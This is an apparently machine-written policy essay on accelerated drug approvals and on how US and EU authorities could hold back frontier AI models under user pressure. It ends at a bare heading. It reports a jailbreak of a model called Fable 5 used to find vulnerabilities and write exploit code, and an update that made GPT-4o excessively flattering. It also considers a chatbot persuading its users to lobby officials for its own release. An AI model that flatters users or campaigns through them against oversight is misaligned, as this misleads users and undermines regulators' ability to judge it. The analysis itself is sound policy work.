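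The diabetics had an advantage few other patients have, because a sensor records glucose every few minutes regardless of what its wearer hopes to see, and its readings reveal a bad dosing program within hours. Duchenne progresses over years, and a boy's strength varies from day to day. But families and researchers could still have filmed treated and untreated boys attempting the same few tasks every three months, and had the films scored by people who didn't know which boys were taking the drug. The changes that parents described to the committee in 2016 would then have been on record, and reviewers could have checked whether the untreated boys showed them too.

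## What happens after an early approval

The FDA approved eteplirsen without determining whether it helped patients, and required its maker, Sarepta, to find out afterward. Officials under pressure from users may find a similar arrangement attractive, so it matters how often such follow-up studies produce an answer and what regulators do when the results are bad.

### From unmet need to a final decision

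To qualify for accelerated approval, a company has to show that a disease is serious and that existing treatments leave many patients without good options. For cancer drugs, the surrogate endpoint is often tumor shrinkage. After approval, the company can sell the drug while the confirmatory trial runs. The FDA then converts the approval to a full one or withdraws it. Because the FDA approves drugs for particular uses, a drug can lose approval for one use and stay on sale for others.

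Officially, accelerated approval does not excuse poor trials. Woodcock and Dunn told the eteplirsen committee that it cannot "compensate for weak or inconsistent clinical findings", and that a company still needs substantial evidence that its drug changes the surrogate. Only the link between the surrogate and the benefit to patients may remain uncertain.

In practice, an official can use the route to give patients a drug that they demand but reviewers doubt, without the agency having to claim that it works. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and elsewhere. The interviewees thought an approval was likely to turn out badly if the FDA had used the route as a "salvage option" for a drug that couldn't earn full approval. But they preferred the route to letting companies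 sell drugs on evidence of safety alone, which might leave patients paying for the drugs themselves and give companies little reason to test whether the drugs work.

### How often early approvals work out

The best figures are for cancer drugs, which received more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to full approval, after a median of 3.1 years. Another 30 (18%) had ended in withdrawal, after a median of 3.8 years, and the other 34 had no outcome yet.

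A full approval doesn't necessarily mean that patients live longer. Estimates of how often they do vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things:

| What is counted | Share with a survival benefit |
|---|---|
| **Approvals that became full approvals** | 33% (34 of 102) |
| **The same, plus withdrawn approvals, counted as failures** | 26% (34 of 132) |
| **All approvals, including those still pending** | At least 20% (34 of 166) |
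| **Medicare patients given the drugs, 2012–2020** | 45% (about 81,000 of 179,000) |

The first three rows use Tibau and colleagues' data. The last row comes from *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how many people on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, took each drug before the FDA settled its status. The share in that row is higher partly because some of the drugs that extend life are very widely used. Using the same method, the paper estimated that 17% of the patients had received a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew.

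Researchers also disagree about what should count as confirmation. Naci and colleagues cite research in which more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again in the confirmatory trial. Such a trial can satisfy the FDA without showing that the drug extends life. A drug that only makes patients feel better can also be worth having, but companies often don't report whether it does. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined had results on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

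The gains from early approval are large but concentrated in a few drugs. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life, and that three of the 90 approvals they studied accounted for 68% of the total. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year of life gained. If a regulator had refused all 90, patients would have avoided many useless treatments, but many patients would have died sooner.

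Some companies also finish their trials late. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials were behind schedule. By August 2025, 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their deadlines, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*.

### Taking away a drug that people use

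Unlike patients harmed by a delayed approval, the people who would lose an approved drug are easy to find. A patient whose cancer has stopped growing will probably credit the drug, whether or not it was the cause, and the patients who died while taking it can't testify. The company also has sales to protect.

Most companies withdraw a drug's approved use after a failed confirmatory trial if the FDA asks. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three withdrawals that companies have contested. But the FDA may hesitate to ask. When the liver drug Ocaliva failed its confirmatory trial in 2024, the agency refused it full approval but left it on sale while considering more data. In 2025 the agency found further safety problems and asked the company to withdraw the drug, and the company did.

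Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, was the first of the contested cases. In December 2007 an FDA committee voted 5 to 4 against approving it for advanced breast cancer. The FDA granted accelerated approval on 22 February 2008 because the drug slowed tumor growth. The New York Times reported that in later trials the drug delayed growth by only one to three months and did not prolong patients' lives or improve their quality of life. Deaths caused by the treatment offset some of its benefit.

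The committee voted 12 to 1 in July 2010 to revoke the approval, and the FDA proposed doing so in December. Genentech demanded a hearing, held in June 2011, which ended in a 6 to 0 vote for withdrawal (The ASCO Post). Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval on 18 November 2011 (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*), nearly four years after the first negative vote and 11 months after the FDA's proposal. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so this was an easier case than removing a drug altogether.

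Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, was harder to remove. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 because women who took it in a trial had fewer births before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to find out whether their babies were healthier. A confirmatory trial nearly four times as large found neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies, and the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing it on 5 October 2020.

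The company, which later became part of Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the request, another 14 to hold the hearing, and nearly six more to decide. At the hearing, which Witten (2023) summarizes in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, some patients credited Makena with helping them. Covis argued that the confirmatory trial had enrolled women at lower risk, and proposed keeping the drug on sale for a high-risk group while it ran another study. Its evidence for that group came from 87 women it had picked out of the failed trial. Covis also warned that minority communities, where premature birth is more common, would lose their only option, to which one committee member replied that nobody needs a drug that doesn't work.

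Covis also said a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market. The committee's patient representative thought the opposite. If doctors could prescribe the drug, she said, she would "find a way to get it" instead of joining a trial in which she might receive a placebo. Another member worried that women would hesitate to try a drug the FDA had just withdrawn. The committee voted 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on sale during a new study.

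The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena on 6 April 2023, 30 months after proposing to. During those months, women continued to receive injections that had no proven benefit and whose known risks include blood clots. Fortune (2023) reported that the withdrawal was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug approved on early data off the market. Even afterward, doctors could use up existing supplies, and pharmacies could mix the active ingredient themselves under certain conditions, according to FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*.

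### Aducanumab and the insurer's veto

The FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, in June 2021. Its advisory committee had voted against full approval because the evidence that the drug slowed patients' decline was too weak. The agency instead granted accelerated approval, using the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain as a surrogate for slower decline. Three committee members resigned after the decision.

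Accelerated approval makes the most sense when researchers haven't had time to measure a drug's benefit. But Biogen had already tested whether its drug slowed patients' decline, and the results were unconvincing. By relying on a surrogate measure instead, the FDA gave more weight to indirect evidence than to direct evidence. A congressional investigation later raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around the requirement for full approval.

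Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug. Medicare decided to pay for it and similar drugs only for patients in studies that would gather more evidence. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare* found that most people who commented on this decision thought evidence of benefit was lacking. Public comments don't always favor access, especially when the decision is about who pays.

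In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. The FDA never had to take the drug away from patients, probably because Medicare's refusal to pay had kept most of them from starting it. That refusal limited the consequences of the approval, but patients never learned whether the drug worked.

### Elevidys

Sarepta's Elevidys is a single infusion that gives boys with Duchenne a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. The FDA's reviewers doubted that the amount of this protein predicted how well a boy could move. Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy's *Should FDA Grant Accelerated Approval to Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy?* (2023) reports that the two showed no correlation in the only randomized trial completed by then. An advisory committee narrowly supported accelerated approval in May 2023. The FDA granted it in June, but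 only for boys aged four and five who could still walk. The price was $3.2 million per patient.

The confirmatory trial missed its main goal that October, but the FDA expanded the approval to more boys in June 2024, as Citeline's *Sarepta Obtains Broader DMD Label For Elevidys* reported. The agency gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and older who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

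In 2025 patients died of acute liver failure after receiving the treatment. In July the FDA, under new leadership, bypassed the formal withdrawal procedure and demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments. Parents who wanted the treatment for their sons campaigned to restore access, and the agency soon let shipments resume for patients who could walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues criticize the halt as abrupt, because the formal procedure would have given families a chance to be heard and to prepare. But that procedure took 30 months for Makena, and an agency investigating deaths may need to act within days.

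Boys who can no longer walk are less likely to benefit from Elevidys, so the evidence could justify treating them differently from boys who can still walk. The parents' protest therefore doesn't prove that the FDA gave in to pressure. BioCentury's *FDA's label changes to Sarepta's Elevidys address physician concerns* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the FDA removed boys who can no longer walk from the label and added its most prominent type of warning.

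Sarepta is now trying to make the treatment available again to patients who can't walk. In March 2026 it began recruiting about 25 of them for a study that adds an immune-suppressing drug before and after the infusion, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Initiation of Screening and Enrollment for ENDEAVOR Cohort 8* (2026). Sarepta expects the first results from the full group in early 2027. The study has no placebo group and mainly examines safety and protein levels, so it can't establish whether the treatment helps these patients move. Elevidys remains on sale for patients who can walk, and brought in $98.1 million in the second quarter of 2026. A long-term study comparing treated patients with others was still open in August, according to an FDA letter (2026).

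### What the 2022 law changed

After the aducanumab controversy, Congress gave the FDA new powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must specify the trial's conditions, which may include enrollment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress every 180 days. If a trial fails or a company neglects it, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug's approval.

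*For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement* (Conti, 2025) describes the agency's draft definition of "underway". The company must have started enrolling patients, set a realistic completion date and made enough progress to suggest that it will finish on time. If recruitment is likely to be difficult once the drug is on sale, the FDA may require the company to finish enrolling first. The agency can make exceptions for very rare diseases. The law also raised the maximum fine to $10 million, but Conti thinks a later Supreme Court ruling has made the fines largely unusable.

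Starting trials early seems to help. In Tibau and colleagues' study, approvals with a trial under way became full approvals after a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 for the rest. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, found that drugs that failed were withdrawn after a median of 3.8 years with a trial under way and 7.3 without. Companies may start trials sooner when they have more confidence in a drug, so the timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

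It is harder to tell how much the law has achieved. Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* reports that of 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten had confirmatory trials under way or complete. But 11 products is a small sample, and three-quarters of the earlier cancer approvals that had reached an outcome also had trials under way. Withdrawals of cancer uses rose from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then, but most were voluntary, and the increase began before the law passed. The FDA has used the faster procedure in one contested case, removing the cancer drug Pepaxto seven months after proposing to do so. Bevacizumab's case took 11 months under the old rules, so the improvement over Makena may partly reflect how slow Makena's case was.

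Stricter conditions on early approval could also shift approvals to another route. Researchers who studied 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025 worry that the FDA now uses accelerated approval too little, RAPS reported. If the agency instead gives full approval on similar evidence, the company can avoid the confirmatory trial that the law was meant to speed up.

Elevidys shows that the reform can get evidence to officials sooner but doesn't ensure that they will act on it. The drug's confirmatory trial reported four months after the first approval, so it must have been well under way beforehand, as Congress wanted. The FDA had the results quickly and expanded the approval anyway. By giving full approval for boys who could walk, it also gave up the faster withdrawal procedure for that group, because the procedure covers only accelerated approvals.

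### When early approval limits the harm

The approval threshold, *H*/(*B* + *H*), depends heavily on what happens after approval. As an invented example, suppose a product would do as much good each year if it works as harm if it doesn't, and a trial would take three years to show whether it works. Approving it now brings three years of benefit (*B*) if it works and causes three years of harm (*H*) if it doesn't, so the threshold is 3/(3 + 3), or 50%.

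If the regulator needs another two years to remove a failed product, the harm lasts five years and the threshold rises to 5/8, or 63%. If early approval also delays the trial by three years, because people won't join a study when they can get the product without it, the threshold rises to 8/11, or 73%. Many early approvals look reasonable only if one assumes that the trial and any withdrawal will be prompt. An official who doubts either should demand stronger evidence before approving.

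Early approval limits harm only if the confirmatory trial can still recruit after the product goes on sale and has a deadline with consequences for missing it. Accelerated approval enforces deadlines weakly, because a drug stays on the market after a missed deadline unless the FDA or the company acts. People should also be able to stop using the product, as they can with a pill but not with a gene therapy. The regulator must also have the legal power and political will to withdraw the product.

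Recruitment could be easier for driving software than for drugs. Patients can get an approved drug from a pharmacy without joining a trial, but a carmaker controls which cars have its software. It could turn the software on for a random half of the owners who ask for it and compare the two groups, as long as the comparison begins before everyone has access. Because fatal crashes are so rare, the comparison would have to count injuries or less serious crashes, or use surrogates such as hard braking.

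Deadlines are more likely to fail for AI systems than for drugs, because a drug's formula stays the same during its trial, while a company may update its software every few weeks. A three-year trial could produce a reliable answer about a version that nobody uses any more. A regulator could require a new comparison for each major update, but somebody would have to decide which updates are major, and the company would know much more about that than the regulator.

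A maker can easily switch off software that runs under its control everywhere at once, whereas withdrawing a drug can mean waiting for pharmacies to use up their stock. Switching it off doesn't undo the crashes the software has already caused, and nobody can recall an AI model that people have downloaded.

The weakest point of early approval may be the regulator's willingness to withdraw the software later. Withdrawal would affect every user on the same day, and the company could show each of them a message naming the official responsible, much as Uber did with New York's mayor. The makers of the drugs Avastin and Makena had no comparable way to reach their patients directly.

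## Who can hold back a frontier model, and how users might press them

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to cut off all users of a frontier model in a single evening. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

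Anthropic had not needed anyone's approval to release the model, and the department used export law to withdraw it. American officials can therefore hold back a frontier model, but they have no published standard for doing so and no regular procedure that users could take part in.

### The June export order

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The administration then told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, Fortune (2026) reported. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder.

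The two sides describe the next few hours differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. According to The Decoder, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Anthropic refused. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable.

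In the letter, Commerce told Anthropic that it now needed a license to export the two models. Commerce can impose such a requirement on a single company, confidentially and without notice. Its authority to do so here depends on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a chatbot user receives only the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

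The department could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy, so access does give the technology away. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rules don't treat compiled software as this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreign nationals from every country. A company must obey such a letter while lawyers argue over it, so the letter kept the model offline for more than two weeks despite its doubtful authority.

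Commerce dropped the license requirement on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce, especially on access by foreigners.

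### What officials can do now

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which seemed to rule out licensing. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

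That sentence limits only what agencies can do under the section. Another clause preserves departments' existing powers, so the order did not prevent Commerce from using export law.

The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Forlini (2026) wrote that only companies that chose to take part would know the details. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. OpenAI's experience in June supports that description. At the government's request, the company first released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small set of approved customers. It had good reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost a model for refusing a similar request.

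The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, has no power to approve or refuse them. It works through agreements with companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The executive order doesn't name CAISI, but it gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a consulting role. CAISI's findings can still matter to the people who decide. Its researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

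State laws mostly require companies to disclose their safety practices. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and lets the state's attorney general seek fines. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving officials ways to check their claims. It says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. California's law doesn't require state approval to release a model, so users who want a model sooner have no application to support.

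The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a model. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission acts through its AI Office and has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Companies don't need the office's approval before launching a model.

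| | Power under current law | Can it stop people using a model? |
|---|---|---|
| **US Commerce Department** | Require a license for exports | Yes in practice, on disputed authority |
| **NSA and the White House framework** | Decide which models are covered and test them early if the company agrees | Not formally |
| **CAISI** | Test models by agreement | No |
| **California** | Require safety frameworks and incident reports, and seek fines | Not by refusing approval |
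| **European Commission** | Investigate, fine, and order restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, once the model is on the market |

Users who wanted to influence these decisions would mostly have to write to politicians. Political appointees made the June decision, and they opened no docket for public comments. The studies of rulemaking, in which career staff have to answer arguments on the record, are therefore a poor guide to how such officials would respond. Uber's riders, who wrote to a mayor and a council, may be a better comparison.

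### What proposals would add

Anthropic and OpenAI both dislike case-by-case decisions, but they have asked for different things. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI objected to the review itself when it began its limited release of GPT-5.6. Axios quotes the company as saying such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders.

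In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Under the plan, companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation serve the companies it is supposed to control.

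The wait would apply to a company's use of its own model for research, and need not keep the public from using it. Customers would probably not notice, so a company that disliked the rule would find it hard to rouse them against it. If a regulator blocked training, customers would similarly not notice, because they would never have used the model. A power to block release is more likely to provoke a campaign, especially if the company has already announced the product and let some people try it.

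The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would come closer to requiring approval before deployment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing program for advanced AI at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying such systems unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach. If Congress later added one as a threshold for approval, users' views would be relevant to that choice.

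### What Anthropic's customers did in June

Customers responded to the loss of Fable 5, but there is no sign that Anthropic organized them. In its statement, the company apologized for the disruption and did not ask anyone to contact an official. The most prominent response was an open letter from cybersecurity specialists, led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the software company Corridor. AI Village, a group of AI security specialists, says it helped draft the letter (*On Fable and Export Controls*). Axios described the signatories as "loosely organized" and counted more than 40 on the Sunday after the order (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). By Tuesday there were more than 125 (Nusca, *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*, 2026).

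The letter was much better evidence than a typical user campaign, because its authors knew the subject and made a claim that others could test. They said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi, a Chinese model, also had the capability that had alarmed officials. Stamos also explained why the capability was useful. Code that demonstrates a flaw can help an attacker, but security teams use the same code to work out how to protect their systems. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automated attacks.

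Anthropic later ran the comparison and reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the demonstration, it said, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test. The increase from 40 signatures to 125 added little by comparison, because the number of signatures didn't affect whether the claim was true.

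Ordinary users were less vocal. A Change.org petition called *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5* appeared the day after the order and had apparently collected 49 signatures at one count. Its arguments closely follow Anthropic's statement, including the demand for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical fact". Software that compares wording would link the petition to Anthropic, but anyone could have copied the public statement, so the match isn't evidence that the company was involved. Because the petition repeated Anthropic's arguments, its signatures added no information about the jailbreak. The government had published no technical account of its own, so the petitioners had only the company's version to repeat.

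The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion, a startup that makes software for lawyers and uses Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June. A lawsuit requires a customer to say what harm it has suffered and gives the government a chance to answer. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational material that the law protects from some controls, which is more useful to the decision than saying that it misses the product.

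The public response was small because few people could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it was available, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The controls ended within three weeks, but the government was negotiating with Anthropic throughout, and the new classifier and security commitments could explain the reversal without any outside pressure.

No AI company is known to have asked its users to press officials for the release of a frontier model, or to have funded a coalition of users for that purpose. Companies and their leaders spend heavily on politics in other ways. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports more regulation.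 Both groups try to influence elections and public debate, which they can do without asking customers to contact officials.

### Users who wanted an old model back

The best-known protest by users of an AI model targeted the company that made it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Large numbers of users complained, many under the slogan "#Keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Protests continued, but this time OpenAI did not restore it.

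Huiqian Lai (2026) studied the backlash by analyzing 1,482 social media posts. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and did not want to start again with a model that behaved differently. Others were attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that taking away the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Posts under a protest slogan overrepresent people who are upset, so the study is evidence of why people protested but not of how many users felt the same way.

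OpenAI had no better way to learn how much losing the model mattered to the protesters than to listen to them, but people attached to a model are badly placed to judge whether it is safe. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to a relative's suicide. OpenAI has contested such claims in court. If a regulator had ordered the model's withdrawal while those allegations were being examined, it would have heard from thousands of people who loved the model, some of whom might have been among those most at risk from it.

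OpenAI had already learned that users' approval could mislead it. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it after a few days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that users who tried the update had liked it. The company relied on the users' response and afterward called this the wrong decision. Because flattery makes people like a product more, users would be at least as likely to praise a model with this fault as a sound one, and their praise would give an official no reason to become more confident in the model.

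Other users have sued to oppose slower development. Subscribers to several chatbots filed suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

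The suit could affect how companies hold models back, even though it doesn't ask an official to approve a model and a few plaintiffs can't speak for all subscribers. If competitors fear that a voluntary delay will look like collusion, they have a reason to prefer a legal requirement, which each could follow without an agreement with the others. Subscribers have a legitimate interest in getting better products sooner, but antitrust law is not designed to weigh the risks to everyone else.

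### How frontier models differ from cars and drugs

An AI company could reach far more people than Tesla or a drug company can. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If it asked all of them to write to an official and one in 10,000 did, the official would receive 120,000 messages. Many would come from people outside the official's country, but even a much smaller number could overwhelm an office that had never dealt with a campaign.

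Most of these people would already be using an earlier model. They could tell officials what they use AI for and which faults annoy them, but very little about whether the next model has new dangerous capabilities. By contrast, a Tesla owner who praised the American software was at least describing a version of the product under review.

The earlier model also affects the threshold, *H*/(*B* + *H*), because the benefit *B* and the harm *H* are both measured against refusing approval, and refusing a new model leaves people with the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring a benefit of 4 to people who had no AI, and that wrongly approving it would do harm of 4. The threshold is then 4/8, or 50%. If an existing model already provides three-quarters of the benefit, *B* falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 4/5, or 80%. But if existing models already make most of the harm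 possible, *H* falls too, which lowers the threshold. The security specialists were in effect arguing in June that *H* was close to zero, because an attacker could get the same help from models that remained on sale.

Some of the most serious risks fall on people who don't use the product. A hospital patient may be harmed by a cyberattack without ever having used the chatbot that helped plan it. Pedestrians face a similar risk from driving software, but they live near the cars and can report what they see. The future victims of a cyberattack could be anywhere, and no one can identify them in advance. They may also benefit from a model they never use, if it helps defenders find a flaw before attackers do. The company's customer list would include those defenders but not the other people they protect.

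Officials may be unable to publish the evidence. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the tests that determine which models the executive order covers are secret, as is the threshold. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. But an official who refuses a model on secret grounds can't answer a company that tells its users the refusal is baseless. If the official later reverses the decision, outsiders can't tell whether new test results justified the change or pressure distorted the official's judgment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the executive order, warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, and the warning applies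 equally well to secret decisions about the models.

### A product that can argue for itself

Unlike a car or a drug, a chatbot can talk to its users about regulation. It can argue that a delay is a mistake, answer objections, and then draft a letter in each user's own style. Software that looks for copied text would miss these letters.

Chatbots have changed people's political opinions in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. A conversation changed people's views by roughly 40% to 50% more than reading a short message written by the same AI. Further training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and instructing them how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference.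 The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots that supported a candidate in a national election. In the United States, a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters about 10 points.

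Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paying attention, so the effects could be weaker on people who open an app for help with a spreadsheet. But people may trust an assistant they use every day more than an unfamiliar chatbot in an experiment, and they probably know less about model testing than about presidential candidates. Both studies used models older than those people use now, and neither measured whether anyone would write to an official afterward. Because training and instructions mattered so much, a company's decision to make its chatbot argue for a release might matter more than the chatbot's general ability.

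A company with a billion users could fill officials' inboxes without changing anyone's mind, because a tiny fraction of those users would be enough. Persuasion by its chatbot could have more effect on wider public opinion. Officials who doubt that the letter-writers are representative can consult an opinion poll, but the poll would be a weaker check if many respondents had discussed the subject with the company's chatbot. There is no evidence that any AI company has used its chatbot this way. Users might object strongly if they found out, and legislators could reasonably see the attempt as an example of the danger, as many did when TikTok urged its users to contact Congress.

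### What the wider public wants

For now, polls show much less enthusiasm for AI than a regulator would infer from enthusiastic users' letters. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. Only 8% said too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

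If one American in 12 thinks AI is developing too slowly, that is still about 20 million adults, more than enough for a huge campaign. An official who received a million sincere letters asking for faster releases could therefore be hearing from a small minority. AI is now so common that many of the people who want slower development must use it themselves, so the two sides are not simply users and non-users.

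Polls survey people whom the company didn't choose, but their respondents know no more about a particular model than its customers do. The 64% is relevant when legislators set the approval threshold, but it is not evidence that any given model is dangerous. Refusing a safe model because AI is unpopular distorts the decision as much as approving a dangerous one because its users are excited.

### Pressure to restrict too much

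The formula for pressure can be reversed to describe this. Suppose approving a model brings a political penalty, *L*, whether or not the model turns out to be safe. The regulator will then approve only if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than *L*, so the threshold rises to (*H* + *L*)/(*B* + *H*). With *B* = 1, *H* = 4 and *L* = 0.5, it rises from 80% to 90%, the same level that fear of blame produced in the earlier example.

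The events of June may be an example. Before the order, the known pressure on officials came from companies that wanted restriction. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and also developed competing models, so it had reasons both to oppose restriction and to favor it. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. Amazon's researchers had supplied a specific finding that others could check, which is the kind of evidence officials should want. But a call from a chief executive to a cabinet member can make a finding seem more serious than it is, and officials who had just heard from several companies would have expected to be blamed severely if an attack followed.

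The settlement also burdened users. Anthropic said its new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Those interruptions may be worthwhile if they prevent serious attacks, but they are hard to justify if the classifier blocks only what older models will do anyway. Before acting, officials could have found out which was the case by running the Amazon researchers' prompts on a few models already on sale.

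## Procedures for deciding while a campaign is running

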